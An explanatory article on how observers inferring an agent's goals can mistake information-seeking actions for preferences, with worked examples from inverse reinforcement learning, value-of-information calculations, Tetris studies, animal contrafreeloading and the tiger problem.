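# Telling Exploration from Preference When Inferring an Agent's Goals

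## What is an information-seeking action?

An information-seeking action, or epistemic action, is one that an agent takes to gain information. Such actions make goal inference harder, which is the task of using the actions of an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, to work out what it wants. Agents often don't know their surroundings, so they take some actions to learn about them instead of heading straight for what they want.

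Suppose a person walks up to a box, lifts the lid, looks inside and walks away. They may have been looking for their keys and not found them, or they may have needed an empty box and found this one full. They may have been checking that something was still in its place, in which case they got what they came for, or they may just have been curious. The movements are the same in each case. An observer who assumes that people approach what they like might even conclude that this person likes the box.

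### Goals, rewards and beliefs

To reason about cases like this numerically, researchers usually write the agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. For someone looking for keys, the function might assign 10 to having the keys at the end and 0 to not having them. These numbers represent what the person pursues and how strongly, but they need not correspond to anything in the person's head.

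Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, whereas inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert demonstrates some routes through a city, and the learner has to recover the reward function behind them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its statement of the problem from a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and adds the standard warning that the problem is ill-posed, because many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any record of behaviour, because it makes every possible behaviour equally good.

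A second unknown is what the person at the box thought was inside. A belief state is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the ways the world might be, for example 0.7 that the keys are in this box and 0.3 that they are in the drawer. The standard model of an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a POMDP in which the goal determines the reward, the agent sees only part of the world's state, and it chooses each action based on its goal and its current belief state.

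An observer can run such a model backwards to infer an agent's goal and beliefs from its actions. For each combination of a goal and a belief state, the observer estimates how probable the observed actions would be, then weights that probability by how plausible the combination was beforehand. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this procedure, which it calls Bayesian inverse planning and credits to Baker and colleagues (2009). In the box example, an agent who wants the keys and thinks they are probably inside would be likely to lift the lid, then leave if there were no keys. The hypothesis that the agent likes the box predicts the departure poorly.

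### Epistemic and pragmatic actions

The usual terms for acting to find something out and acting to reach a goal, "epistemic action" and "pragmatic action", come from cognitive science. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) defines a pragmatic action as one whose primary function is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal. It defines an epistemic action as a physical action whose primary function is to improve the agent's own thinking by reducing the memory it needs, the number of mental steps, or the chance of a mistake. Scouting unfamiliar terrain before choosing a campsite is an epistemic action. Leaving a key in a shoe as a reminder is also one, though the agent learns nothing new about the world from it, so the category is somewhat wider than information-seeking.

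Kirsh and Maglio made the case with Tetris. Shapes fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high, and the player can turn a shape by 90 degrees, shift it left or right, or drop it. Full rows disappear, and the game speeds up as the player clears more of them. Players have so little time that one would expect them to make only the moves that bring the shape to its resting place. Kirsh and Maglio reasoned that if epistemic actions occur even here, they probably occur nearly everywhere. Moves that look pointless are also easy to spot in Tetris, because every move takes the shape either closer to its final position or further from it.

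They recorded players' keystrokes and their timing, and compared the number of turns with what a purely pragmatic player would need. A shape with four distinct orientations starts and ends in one chosen at random each time, so it needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 turns with equal probability, or 1.5 on average. Players turned the shapes more than this kind of baseline predicts.

Kirsh and Maglio doubted that the surplus turns were false starts, in which the player guesses at a placement, begins turning, then thinks of something better. False starts waste time. A player who overshoots the right orientation needs one to three more turns to get back to it, with an average of about 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, so a good player would do better to wait. Some turns also came within the first 100 milliseconds, when the shape was not yet fully on the screen and the player often could not have known what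 it was.

Those very early turns make more sense as a way to identify the shape. At medium speed a shape falls one row every 150 milliseconds, so it can take about half a second to come fully into view, and turning it exposes the hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. The best evidence for this explanation is that players turned shapes selectively. When the visible part fits several shapes, the column where it appears sometimes shows which one it is. Players were more likely to turn shapes that could not be identified even from the column. They turned shapes that could be identified from the column no more than they turned completely unambiguous ones, though none of them reported noticing, when interviewed, that shapes start in different columns. This selectivity is hard to explain if the early turns were only for positioning.

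Later turns can save time in a different way. To see whether a shape would fit in another orientation, a player can imagine it turned or simply turn it. Kirsh and Maglio estimate that a physical turn takes as little as 100 milliseconds and a mental one roughly 800 to 1,200. The mental figure comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched. It seems to rest on total reaction times, which include seeing the shapes and pressing a button, so the real gap is probably smaller. But it would have to be much smaller for imagining the turn to be as fast as making it.

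They also found a check that is hard to mistake for progress, because it takes the shape away from where the player wants it. In about 1% of drops, the player first moved the shape to the side wall and then back to its column, apparently to count squares and confirm that the column was right. Players did this mostly before long drops, when a mistake was most likely. Experts dropped shapes from about 16 squares up on average, and from about 20 when they had made the check.

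Most actions are less clear-cut, and a single action can serve both purposes. Turning a shape in the direction it has to go anyway may also help the player recognise it. Kirsh and Maglio admit that this often makes it hard to prove why a player made a given move, or to say how much each purpose contributed. Similarly, someone who lifts the lid of the box, sees the keys and takes them has both found something out and got what they wanted. They would have had to lift the lid to get the keys even if they already knew the keys were there.

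Researchers dispute how much skilled players rely on such moves. In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh tracked two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. For the player whose results they report in detail, the share of shapes given extra turns rose from 4% as a beginner to 5% and then 7% as an "expert". The extra turns were much more common for some shapes than for others, which suggests they weren't slips of the finger, since slips should affect all shapes equally.

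Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, found something very different in 173 games by 59 players, most of them played at tournaments. By their stricter criteria, no player who scored over 100,000 points made a wall check on more than 2% of shapes. In one game of more than a million points, the player turned only one of 1,281 shapes further than any placement could require. They think the earlier studies' "experts" would have ranked near the bottom of their own sample. The results could therefore both be right, as epistemic moves may become more common early in learning and rarer later. Their version of the game also showed each shape whole from the start, so players couldn't turn a shape before it was fully visible.

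Destefano and colleagues accept that epistemic actions exist, but argue that early turns are mainly pragmatic, because finding out which shape is coming is a necessary step in placing it and thinking could not replace that step. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If an epistemic action is one that the agent takes for the information it yields, an early turn is a clear example, whatever larger plan it belongs to.

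Their more troubling case for goal inference is a shape that goes right to the wall and then comes back three squares. The player may have been checking the column, or may have meant to put the shape by the wall and then seen a better spot. The keystrokes are identical, so Destefano and colleagues could only set rules of varying strictness for sorting them.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard gave the standard answer to when information is worth seeking in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company bidding for a building contract. Howard asked how much the company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before submitting its own. In this example, the information is worth only what it adds to the expected profit by letting the company choose a better bid. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) follows Howard in defining the value of a signal by the use an agent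 can make of it in a decision.

The value of information is the expected value of the best choice after observing, minus the value of the best choice now:

Value of information = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

Here *a* ranges over the available actions, *o* ranges over the possible observations, and *U* is utility, the worth of the outcome to the agent. For each observation, the agent finds its best action and the utility it can expect from that action. It averages these utilities, weighting each by the probability of the observation, and subtracts the utility it could expect by acting at once. The formula leaves out any utility lost by observing, so the agent still has to compare the result with that loss.

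*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives an example in which an investor can buy a stock or a bond. Depending on the state of the world, the stock is worth 3 (with probability 2/3) or −4 (with probability 1/3). The bond is worth 1 in either state. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so an investor who has to choose now buys the bond and gets 1. An investor who could learn the state first would buy the stock in the good state and the bond in the bad one, for an average of (2/3)·3 + (1/3)·1 = 7/3. Learning the state is therefore worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

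If no possible observation would change the choice, the value is zero. Suppose the bond would be the best buy whatever the investor learned. Then the first half of the formula is the average, over everything the investor might learn, of what the bond is worth. That average equals what the bond is worth now, so the two halves cancel. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for people who model health policy, also explains that information has value only if it changes the decision. The value can't be negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learned.

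This calculation works better for lids than for Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio point out that Howard's method requires no knowledge of how the agent reasons, only of its options, probabilities and utilities. But the value of turning a shape after half a second depends on what the player's mind is doing at that moment, so an observer would also need a model of the player's perception and attention to calculate it.

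### Two boxes

The simplest complete example has two boxes, one of which holds a prize worth *g* to the agent. The agent believes the prize is in the left box with probability *p* and in the right box with probability 1 − *p*. It may open one box and keep what it finds. Before opening a box, it can look under one lid, which reduces its payoff by *c* but reveals for certain whether the prize is there. It doesn't matter which lid, because if one box is empty, the prize is in the other.

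An agent that doesn't peek should open the box it thinks likelier. Its guess is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), so the chance that its best guess is wrong is

q = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

and it can expect (1 − *q*)·*g*. An agent that peeks always gets the prize but pays for the look, which leaves *g* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives *q*·*g* − *c*. The value of the information is *q*·*g*, and peeking pays when

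q·g > c

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a peek costs 1. At *p* = 0.5 the agent has no idea where the prize is, so *q* = 0.5 and the peek is worth 5. The agent should peek, because it can then expect 9, compared with 5 from guessing. At *p* = 0.95, *q* is 0.05 and the peek is worth 0.5, which is less than it costs. The agent should open the left box without peeking and expect 9.5, compared with 9 if it peeked. The break-even points are *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.9, and between them the agent should peek first.

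Whether the agent should peek depends as much on the value of the prize as on the agent's uncertainty. At *p* = 0.95 it should still peek if the prize is worth more than 20, and at *p* = 0.5 it shouldn't if the prize is worth less than 2. An agent that peeks into the left box, finds it empty and opens the right one has approached a box and left it, much like the person with the lid, though it never valued the box itself.

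### Kinds of exploration

The two-box agent looks because looking can improve a later choice, so this is instrumental information-seeking. It can also look before choosing. Often, though, an agent can learn about an option only by choosing it. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) gives the example of a diner who has a favourite restaurant and could try a new one.

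In directed exploration, the agent picks an option because it can learn more from that option. Wang and Wilson model this as a bonus added to the expected reward of the less familiar option. In random exploration, the agent's choices are noisier, so it sometimes picks the new restaurant without aiming for the most informative option.

Intrinsic information-seeking is seeking information for its own sake, even when it cannot affect any choice. *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions* cites experiments in which people paid money, exerted physical effort or endured pain to learn a lottery's result immediately, even though knowing it could not change what they won. Finding out is itself a goal for such people, so the rule *q*·*g* > *c* will underestimate how often they lift the lid.

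## How does exploring get mistaken for a preference?

An observer of the two-box agent sees only whether it peeks, and has to work backwards to what it wants. The rule *q*·*g* > *c* is too rigid for that. Real agents slip up, and if the observer assumed perfect choices, one slip would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Researchers usually assume instead that the better an option is, the likelier the agent is to choose it. The most common way to write this down is the Boltzmann choice rule:

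P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·U(b))

The agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). *U*(*a*) is the utility the agent expects from option *a*, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better ones. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. With two options, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference in utility. At β = 1, an agent picks an option that is better by 1 with probability 0.73, and one that is better by 4 with probability 0.98.

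An observer can mistake exploring for a preference by using a full-knowledge model, which assumes that the agent knew the true state of the world when it acted. This is an easy mistake for an observer who can see into the boxes, and the assumption is often reasonable for the expert demonstrators on whom inverse reinforcement learning usually relies. But people are often still learning what is best for them while someone collects data on their choices, as Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

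### Ten peeks in ten trials

Suppose again that the prize adds 10 to the agent's reward, each peek subtracts 1, and β is 1. Before each of ten trials, someone tosses a coin to decide which box gets the prize. The agent peeks every time, then opens the right box. To keep the sums short, we treat the agent as choosing between two plans: peeking and then taking the prize, or opening the more likely box at once.

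| What the observer assumes about the agent | Worth of peeking first | Worth of opening at once | Probability of a peek | Probability of ten peeks in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the prize is, wants only the prize | 9 | 10 | 0.27 | 0.000002 |
| Knows where the prize is, also likes peeking (worth 2) | 11 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Doesn't know (*p* = 0.5), wants only the prize | 9 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
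| Knows where the prize is, also likes peeking (worth 5) | 14 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

An observer with a full-knowledge model might start by assuming that the agent wants only the prize. Peeking then wastes 1, so the agent should do it only by mistake, and the probability of ten mistakes in a row is about 2 in a million. Adding a liking for peeking worth 2 makes each peek *e* (about 2.72) times as probable. Ten peeks therefore favour the liking by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. An observer would have to be extremely sceptical of the liking beforehand to still reject it. More data of the same kind makes the error worse, since after twenty peeks the odds are about 485 million to 1.

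But the agent may have no such liking. If it doesn't know where the prize is, opening a box at once is worth only 5 to it, and it would peek with probability 0.98. This explanation is favored over the liking worth 2 by about 19 to 1.

It would be tempting to conclude that the observer just needs to compare more models and keep the one that fits best. But a knowing agent with a liking worth 5 fits exactly as well as the uncertain one. For the uncertain agent, the advantage of peeking first is *q*·*g* − *c*, as before. For a knowing agent with a liking worth ℓ it is

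(g − c + ℓ) − g = ℓ − c

The two are equal when ℓ = *q*·*g*, the value of the information, which is 5 here. Since the Boltzmann rule depends only on the difference between the two plans, the match holds for every β and any number of trials. Looking for the best-fitting liking doesn't help either. When the agent peeks ten times out of ten, a liking worth more than 5 fits slightly better, but so does an uncertain agent that values the prize at more than 10.

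The two accounts predict different behaviour once someone tells the agent where the prize is, so experiments can distinguish them. An agent that peeked for information should now peek with probability 0.27, while one that likes peeking should keep peeking with probability 0.98.

Anyone who wants to help the agent also needs to know which account is right. An uncertain agent would benefit from being told where the prize is, while one that likes peeking would benefit from more lids to look under. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) draws a similar distinction between two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. When the aim is to imitate an expert, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones as long as they improve the imitation, but they do need to be accurate when the aim is to find out what someone wants.

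Mistakes about how an agent chooses can distort the reward an observer infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, though, the reward error kept shrinking as the assumed model came closer to people's real behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a short-sighted agent in a grid world. The agent looks at most four steps ahead, so it heads for a reward at the bottom and never notices the one at the top. An observer who takes it for an ordinary Boltzmann agent concludes that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one.

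### Different misreadings of the same behaviour

The observer concluded from the ten peeks that the agent likes peeking, but other wrong conclusions are possible. Which one an observer reaches depends largely on what can vary in the model.

Many models assign rewards to places and objects but not to the act of looking, so the observer concludes that the agent likes the thing it inspected, as with the person who seemed to like the box. Something similar can happen in food tests. In the rat trial reported in *Influence of Tenebrio molitor Meal Inclusion (25–45%) on Clinical and Behavioral Responses*, each rat had three minutes in an arena with jars of insect-based, poultry-based and standard feed. The researchers counted an approach whenever a rat moved towards a jar and explored it, for example by sniffing or touching the feed. They used the total number of approaches to measure exploration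 and motivation, and the number for each feed to compare the rats' interest in them. They also shuffled the jars so that a preference for one position couldn't bias the result. But a rat may sniff a feed because it smells good or because it smells strange, and the researchers' method counts both as approaches.

A model that does have a term for looking can produce the error in the table, where the agent seems to like inspecting for its own sake. This error is less misleading about the box, but it implies that the agent will keep looking when there is nothing left to learn.

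If the model doesn't allow the agent to want anything but the prize, the observer may conclude that the agent has no firm goal. Suppose the observer is also sure that the agent knows where the prize is, but lets β vary. Peeking is then always the worse plan, so no value of β can make its probability higher than 0.5. The best fit is β = 0, which makes the ten peeks nearly 500 times as probable as β = 1 does. An agent that checked carefully before every choice then looks as if it chose at random and didn't care about the prize.

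The Boltzmann rule describes an agent that doesn't reliably pick the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that it is not itself a model of learning or exploration. To represent a learner, they have the agent apply the rule to its current estimate of the rewards, and they assume that this estimate approaches the truth over time. Some exploration is noisy, such as the random exploration that Wang and Wilson describe. A low β may then predict the choices well, but it would be wrong to infer that the agent doesn't care what it gets.

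Exploration that stops can look like a change of goals. Suppose that from the sixth trial on, someone marks the box that holds the prize, and the observer doesn't notice the mark. The agent peeks five times and then opens the right box directly five times. If the observer assumes that the agent has full knowledge and a constant liking for peeking, the best-fitting model predicts a peek half the time, which gives this exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the observer instead assumes that the liking was worth 5 and vanished after the fifth trial, the probability is 0.19, almost 200 times higher. The observer would have strong evidence that the agent lost interest in peeking, even though only the agent's knowledge changed.

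Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that assumed the viewer knew their own taste from the start might infer that they once liked all of those genres and that their taste later narrowed.

In that case a long record may correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer's estimates improve fast enough, an observer who knows β can recover how much the viewer likes each option from choice frequencies alone, because the choices made while the viewer was still confused become a smaller share of the record. In the box example with the coin, confused choices don't become a smaller share, because every toss makes the agent uncertain again.

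The result also depends on the kind of learner. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can provably do well by guessing that such a learner's last choice is the best option, but no method can reliably recover how much the learner values the other options.

### Excusing a real preference

Because a liking can exactly match the value of information, an observer can also mistake a preference for exploration. Suppose the agent knows where the prize is and peeks because it enjoys peeking. An observer who assumes that the agent is unsure will find that uncertainty explains all of its behavior, and will conclude that it wants only the prize. If the prize is worth 10 and the liking is worth ℓ, where ℓ is at most 5, the observer can account for the peeking by assuming that the agent's best guess has an ℓ/10 chance of being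 wrong. An observer who can also choose how much the prize is worth can do this for a liking of any size.

People explain away preferences as exploration, both their own and each other's. Someone who opens the biscuit tin whenever they pass it may say they are just checking whether to buy more. This is believable the first time, but less so if they looked ten minutes ago and nobody else has been in the kitchen. Observers are especially tempted to accept such an explanation when they would rather not find the preference.

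A milder form of this mistake is to throw out an agent's early choices because it was "only exploring". Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show how much information this can lose in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. They study an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs, like a gambler with a row of slot machines. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. Once the agent has finished learning, it picks the best option every time, so the observer can't learn from those later choices how much worse the other options are.

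The exploring phase can reveal how far an option's payoff falls below the best one's. One of the agents that Guo and colleagues consider tries all the remaining options in turn, and drops an option once its average payoff has fallen far enough behind the best. It drops a much worse option quickly and a slightly worse one much later, so an observer who knows the dropping rule can estimate the gap from when the agent drops the option. More exploration allows a better estimate, but Guo and colleagues prove that the error for an option can shrink no faster than one over the square root of the number of times the agent is expected to try it.

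The observer needs to know the rule the agent uses to explore. If the agent chooses at random for a fixed period and then sticks with whichever option had the highest payoff, its early choices contain no information about payoffs. The observer also can't rely on a general formula that estimates an option's payoff from how many times the agent chose it. Guo and colleagues show that the error of such an estimate doesn't go away, however long the record is. Early choices can therefore be worthless as evidence or the best evidence available, depending on why the agent made them.

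### Animals that work for food they could have free

Biologists have argued for decades over contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even though they could eat the same food free. Jensen reported in 1963 that rats would do this by pressing a bar, and examined how the behavior depended on the number of rewarded presses they had made. Neuringer found something similar in pigeons in 1969, and Inglis and Ferguson found in 1986 that starlings would search for hidden food instead of eating identical food in plain view. An observer who assumes that animals try to get as much energy as they can for the least effort could wrongly call this behavior a mistake, while one who trusts the choices might wrongly conclude that the animals simply like to work.

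Inglis, Forkman and Lazarus (1997), in *Free food or earned food?*, argued that the animals are gathering information. The free dish is the best place to eat today, but in nature it might run out or another source might improve. An animal that occasionally samples the poorer source keeps its estimate up to date, so it will know where to go when things change. In the two-box example, working for food corresponds to a peek whose benefit comes later.

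This would explain why hungry animals do less of it, since they have more to lose by leaving the best food. But hungry animals would also dig less if they simply enjoyed digging. Inglis and colleagues also reviewed a pattern that is harder for them to explain. Animals with more training on a task work more for their food, although they presumably have less left to learn about it. That seems to fit a habit or an acquired taste better, unless practice makes the work so easy that even a little information is worth it.

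There are several rival explanations. In a 1987 reply to Inglis and Ferguson, Kacelnik argued that starlings may find probing the ground rewarding, regardless of what they learn from it. Osborne suggested in 1977 that some experimenters trained their animals more with one food source than the other, so the animals may have been avoiding or seeking novelty. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* discusses White's competence theory, which holds that animals need to control their surroundings and find success at a task rewarding in itself. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* treats grey parrots' work for food as a sign that they need to forage.

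Effort could plausibly be attractive in itself. In *Effort paradox redux* (2025), Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders review evidence that people and other animals usually avoid effort but sometimes value it and seek it out. They leave open whether people value the effort itself. People may instead credit the effort with good feelings that come from the result, or may work hard only for the rewards.

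Some of the evidence for the information explanation is weak because the explanation is so flexible. In 1991 Forkman varied how much the quality of food patches changed between sessions for Mongolian gerbils. The gerbils worked less for food when the quality changed a lot, and Forkman's explanation was that the information went out of date too quickly to be useful. But Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999) point out in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings* that the opposite result would also have fitted, since an animal in a constant environment soon has nothing new to learn. An observer who can attribute either result to curiosity will never conclude that the animal has a preference.

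Bean and colleagues ran a sharper test, based on another of Forkman's gerbil experiments. They offered eight starlings a dish of free turkey crumbs and a dish of crumbs mixed with sand, covered by a thin plastic sheet that the birds had to pierce. When the sheet was transparent, the birds could see what was in the sand, and they ate mostly from the free dish. When it was opaque, they had to dig to find out, and they ate mostly from the sand. The birds had failed an earlier test of their ability to smell the food through sand, so digging was probably their only way to learn about it.

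If starlings just liked digging, the colour of the sheet shouldn't have mattered, so this is good evidence against Kacelnik's explanation. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they like uncovering food they can't see. Two results also puzzled Bean and colleagues. During training, when there was no free dish, the birds ate equally from beneath the two kinds of sheet, although only the opaque one hid anything. In the main experiment, they kept digging for four days, even though they could surely have learned what was there much sooner. Perhaps they were tracking how much food was left as they ate, but they would have had to notice a change of less than a gram in a 450-gram dish.

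In a second experiment, Bean and colleagues checked whether the birds had learned anything useful. Twelve starlings had access to four dishes with differently coloured rims for an hour a day. One dish was all food, one was 25% food, one was 12.5% food and one was only sand. After three days the experimenters took away the best dish and filled the others with only sand, so that the birds had to rely on memory. Nine of the twelve went first to the dish that had been second best, when four would be expected by chance. In a repeat, nine of eleven did.

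The birds had clearly learned about the poorer dishes, but it is much less clear that they ate from them in order to learn. The learning may have been a side effect of eating. If the birds worked in order to learn, we would expect those that worked more to know more, but Bean and colleagues found no clear sign of that. Depriving the birds of food for eight hours made them eat less from the poorer dishes, but they did just as well on the memory test afterwards. The samples were small, and a bird might learn enough from a few pecks, so these results don't rule out the information explanation. They do suggest that the starlings dug far more than they needed to in order to learn about the dishes.

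Later researchers have sometimes treated the information explanation as settled. In *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings*, Andrews, Viviani and colleagues (2015) placed nestlings in foster broods where they were either the largest or the smallest. As adults, the 18 birds that had been smallest spent more time searching for food in sand than the 19 that had been largest, even though free food was available. The researchers interpret the searching as insurance against future shortages, but they measured how long the birds spent at each bowl and how much they ate, not what they had learned. The disadvantaged birds were also fatter, ate more after going without food, and foraged more efficiently. They may have searched more because food mattered more to them or because searching was easier for them, so the researchers may have mistaken a preference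 for curiosity.

Pets are less keen to work for food. *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021) tested 17 pet cats. Five worked for food at least once before finishing the free food, but none preferred to. *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference* (Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere, 2024) gave 38 dogs a choice between a tray of food and a "snuffle mat" with the same amount hidden among strips of fleece. Over ten meals, the dogs were willing to use the mat while there was still food in the tray, but they didn't prefer it. The dog paper also lists earlier results for other species, including five studies of rats that found a preference for working and two that found none.

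The weak effect in pets fits the information explanation, since an animal that gets its meals from a person has little need to keep track of other sources. Domestic White Leghorn chickens also explore less and work less for food than their wild ancestor, the red jungle fowl. But breeding could have reduced a taste for foraging just as easily as a need for information. The dog study also has a measurement problem like the one in the rat trial. The researchers recorded a dog's first choice as the feeder it first sniffed, touched or ate from, because they couldn't always tell these actions apart in the videos. A dog that sniffed the mat, lost interest and went to the tray would count as having chosen the mat.

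The theory is about life in the wild, where food is unpredictable, but the evidence comes from captive animals. According to *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, nobody has reported contrafreeloading in wild animals. Even the grizzly bears cited in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, which spent more time opening food boxes than eating free food, were captive. Captive animals have plenty to eat and little else to do, so they may work for food out of boredom, which an observer would find hard to tell from curiosity.

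## How can goal inference allow for what the agent did not know?

If an observer assumes that the agent already knows everything relevant, it can explain a look taken to gain information only as a preference or a mistake. The usual fix is to treat both the agent's goals and its beliefs as unknown and infer them together.

The observer begins with a proposal about the agent, consisting of a reward function and a starting belief state. One proposal for the two-box agent is that it values the prize at 10 and thinks each box equally likely to hold it. The observer then goes through the record one action at a time. Before each action, the observer updates the proposed beliefs with whatever the agent could see at that point, and works out how good each option would look to an agent with those beliefs and that reward function. The Boltzmann rule turns these values into probabilities. A proposal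 scores well if it makes the actions that the agent really took probable and was plausible to begin with:

P(b₀, r | a₁ … a_T) ∝ P(b₀, r) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ, r)

Here *r* is the reward function, *b*₀ is the starting belief state, *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, and *b*ₜ is the belief state the agent would have reached by step *t* if it had started from *b*₀. The sign ∝ means that the observer must still divide each score by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer can't tell what the agent saw, the observer must average the product over everything the agent might have seen, weighting each possibility by its probability.

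Belief updating matters because it predicts when an uncertain agent should stop looking. In the last section, uncertainty and a liking for peeking worth 5 explained ten peeks equally well. But an uncertain agent knows where the prize is after one peek, so a second peek in the same trial would favour the explanation that the agent likes peeking.

The inference produces a probability for each combination of goal and belief, and several combinations may explain the agent's behavior well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use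 the night drop box.

### The tiger problem

To compute what an uncertain agent would do, the observer needs a model of how it plans. The tiger problem is a standard small example. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The reward is +10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, to get a report of which side the tiger is on that is right 85% of the time. It can listen as often as it likes, but it can't quit without opening a door, which ends the game.

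This is a complete POMDP. It has two states (tiger on the left or on the right), three actions (listen, open left, open right), and a reward for each action in each state. It also has rules for how actions change the state, and here listening leaves the tiger where it is. Finally, it has a probability for each observation in each state, such as the 85% chance that listening indicates the correct side. Many POMDPs also discount later rewards, but this one doesn't need to.

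At first, opening either door is worth

0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 100 = −45

After one report, the agent can open the door on the other side from the growl, which is safe with probability 0.85. That is worth 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5, so it is still a bad bet. If a second report agrees with the first, the probability that this door is safe rises to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening it is worth about +6.7. Two reports that disagree cancel out, so the agent only has to keep track of how far one side is ahead.

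| Lead of one side in the reports | Chance that the likelier door is safe | Worth of opening it now | Worth of listening again, then playing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The agent should therefore listen until it has heard three more growls from one side than from the other, which takes 4.2 listens on average. It listens only to get the prize and avoid the tiger. But an observer who assumes it already knows where the tiger is would think each listen loses a point for nothing. If the agent listened like this in every game, it would seem to that observer to enjoy the growling.

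An observer who applies the value-of-information formula to one listen at a time will undervalue some listens. Suppose the agent has heard one report and has to open a door straight after the next one. If the second report agrees with the first, the agent opens the door it already favoured. If the second report disagrees, the agent is back at 50–50 and has no reason to prefer the other door. The second listen can't improve the agent's choice, so the formula gives it a value of zero, and listening reduces the agent's reward by 1. The second listen is valuable only because the agent can go on listening afterwards. An observer who looked just one step ahead would therefore have to assume that the agent likes listening to explain the second listen, even after allowing for the agent's uncertainty.

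The observer's conclusion also depends on which rules it assumes. In another common version, the game starts over with a new tiger whenever the agent opens a door. Listening then delays the next prize, so an agent that wants the most reward per action should open a door at a lead of two (about 1.08 per action, against 0.98 at a lead of three). An observer who assumed these rules would judge waiting for a lead of three slightly wasteful.

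### A preference for a truck that isn't there

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people reason about each other in this way. Their participants watched animations of a student going to buy lunch from a Korean, a Lebanese or a Mexican food truck. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks, and one may be empty. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

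Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. He could have eaten at the Lebanese truck without walking any further, but he walked back to the Korean one, so he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese by enough to justify the walk. He therefore can't have passed the Korean truck in the hope of finding Lebanese food. He must have been hoping for the Mexican truck, and have thought there was some chance of finding it.

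The size of the preference depends on that chance. Suppose the far spot is 10 steps beyond the Korean truck, each step costs 1, and the student thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability *p*. If he walks on, he gets the Mexican lunch minus 10 with probability *p*, and otherwise the Korean lunch minus 20 for the round trip. This beats eating at the Korean truck at once only if

M − K > 10 · (2/p − 1)

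where *M* and *K* are what the two lunches are worth to him. At *p* = 0.9 the Mexican lunch has to be worth at least 12 more than the Korean one. At *p* = 0.5 it has to be worth 30 more, and at *p* = 0.1 it has to be worth 190 more. A single walk reveals which truck he likes best, but not how much he likes it unless the observer also knows what he expected.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model, Bayesian theory of mind, tries seven reward levels for each truck, from −20 to 100, along with a grid of starting beliefs. The student in the model sees whatever is in his line of sight but may sometimes miss something. Baker and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with 16 people's average ratings of how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building.

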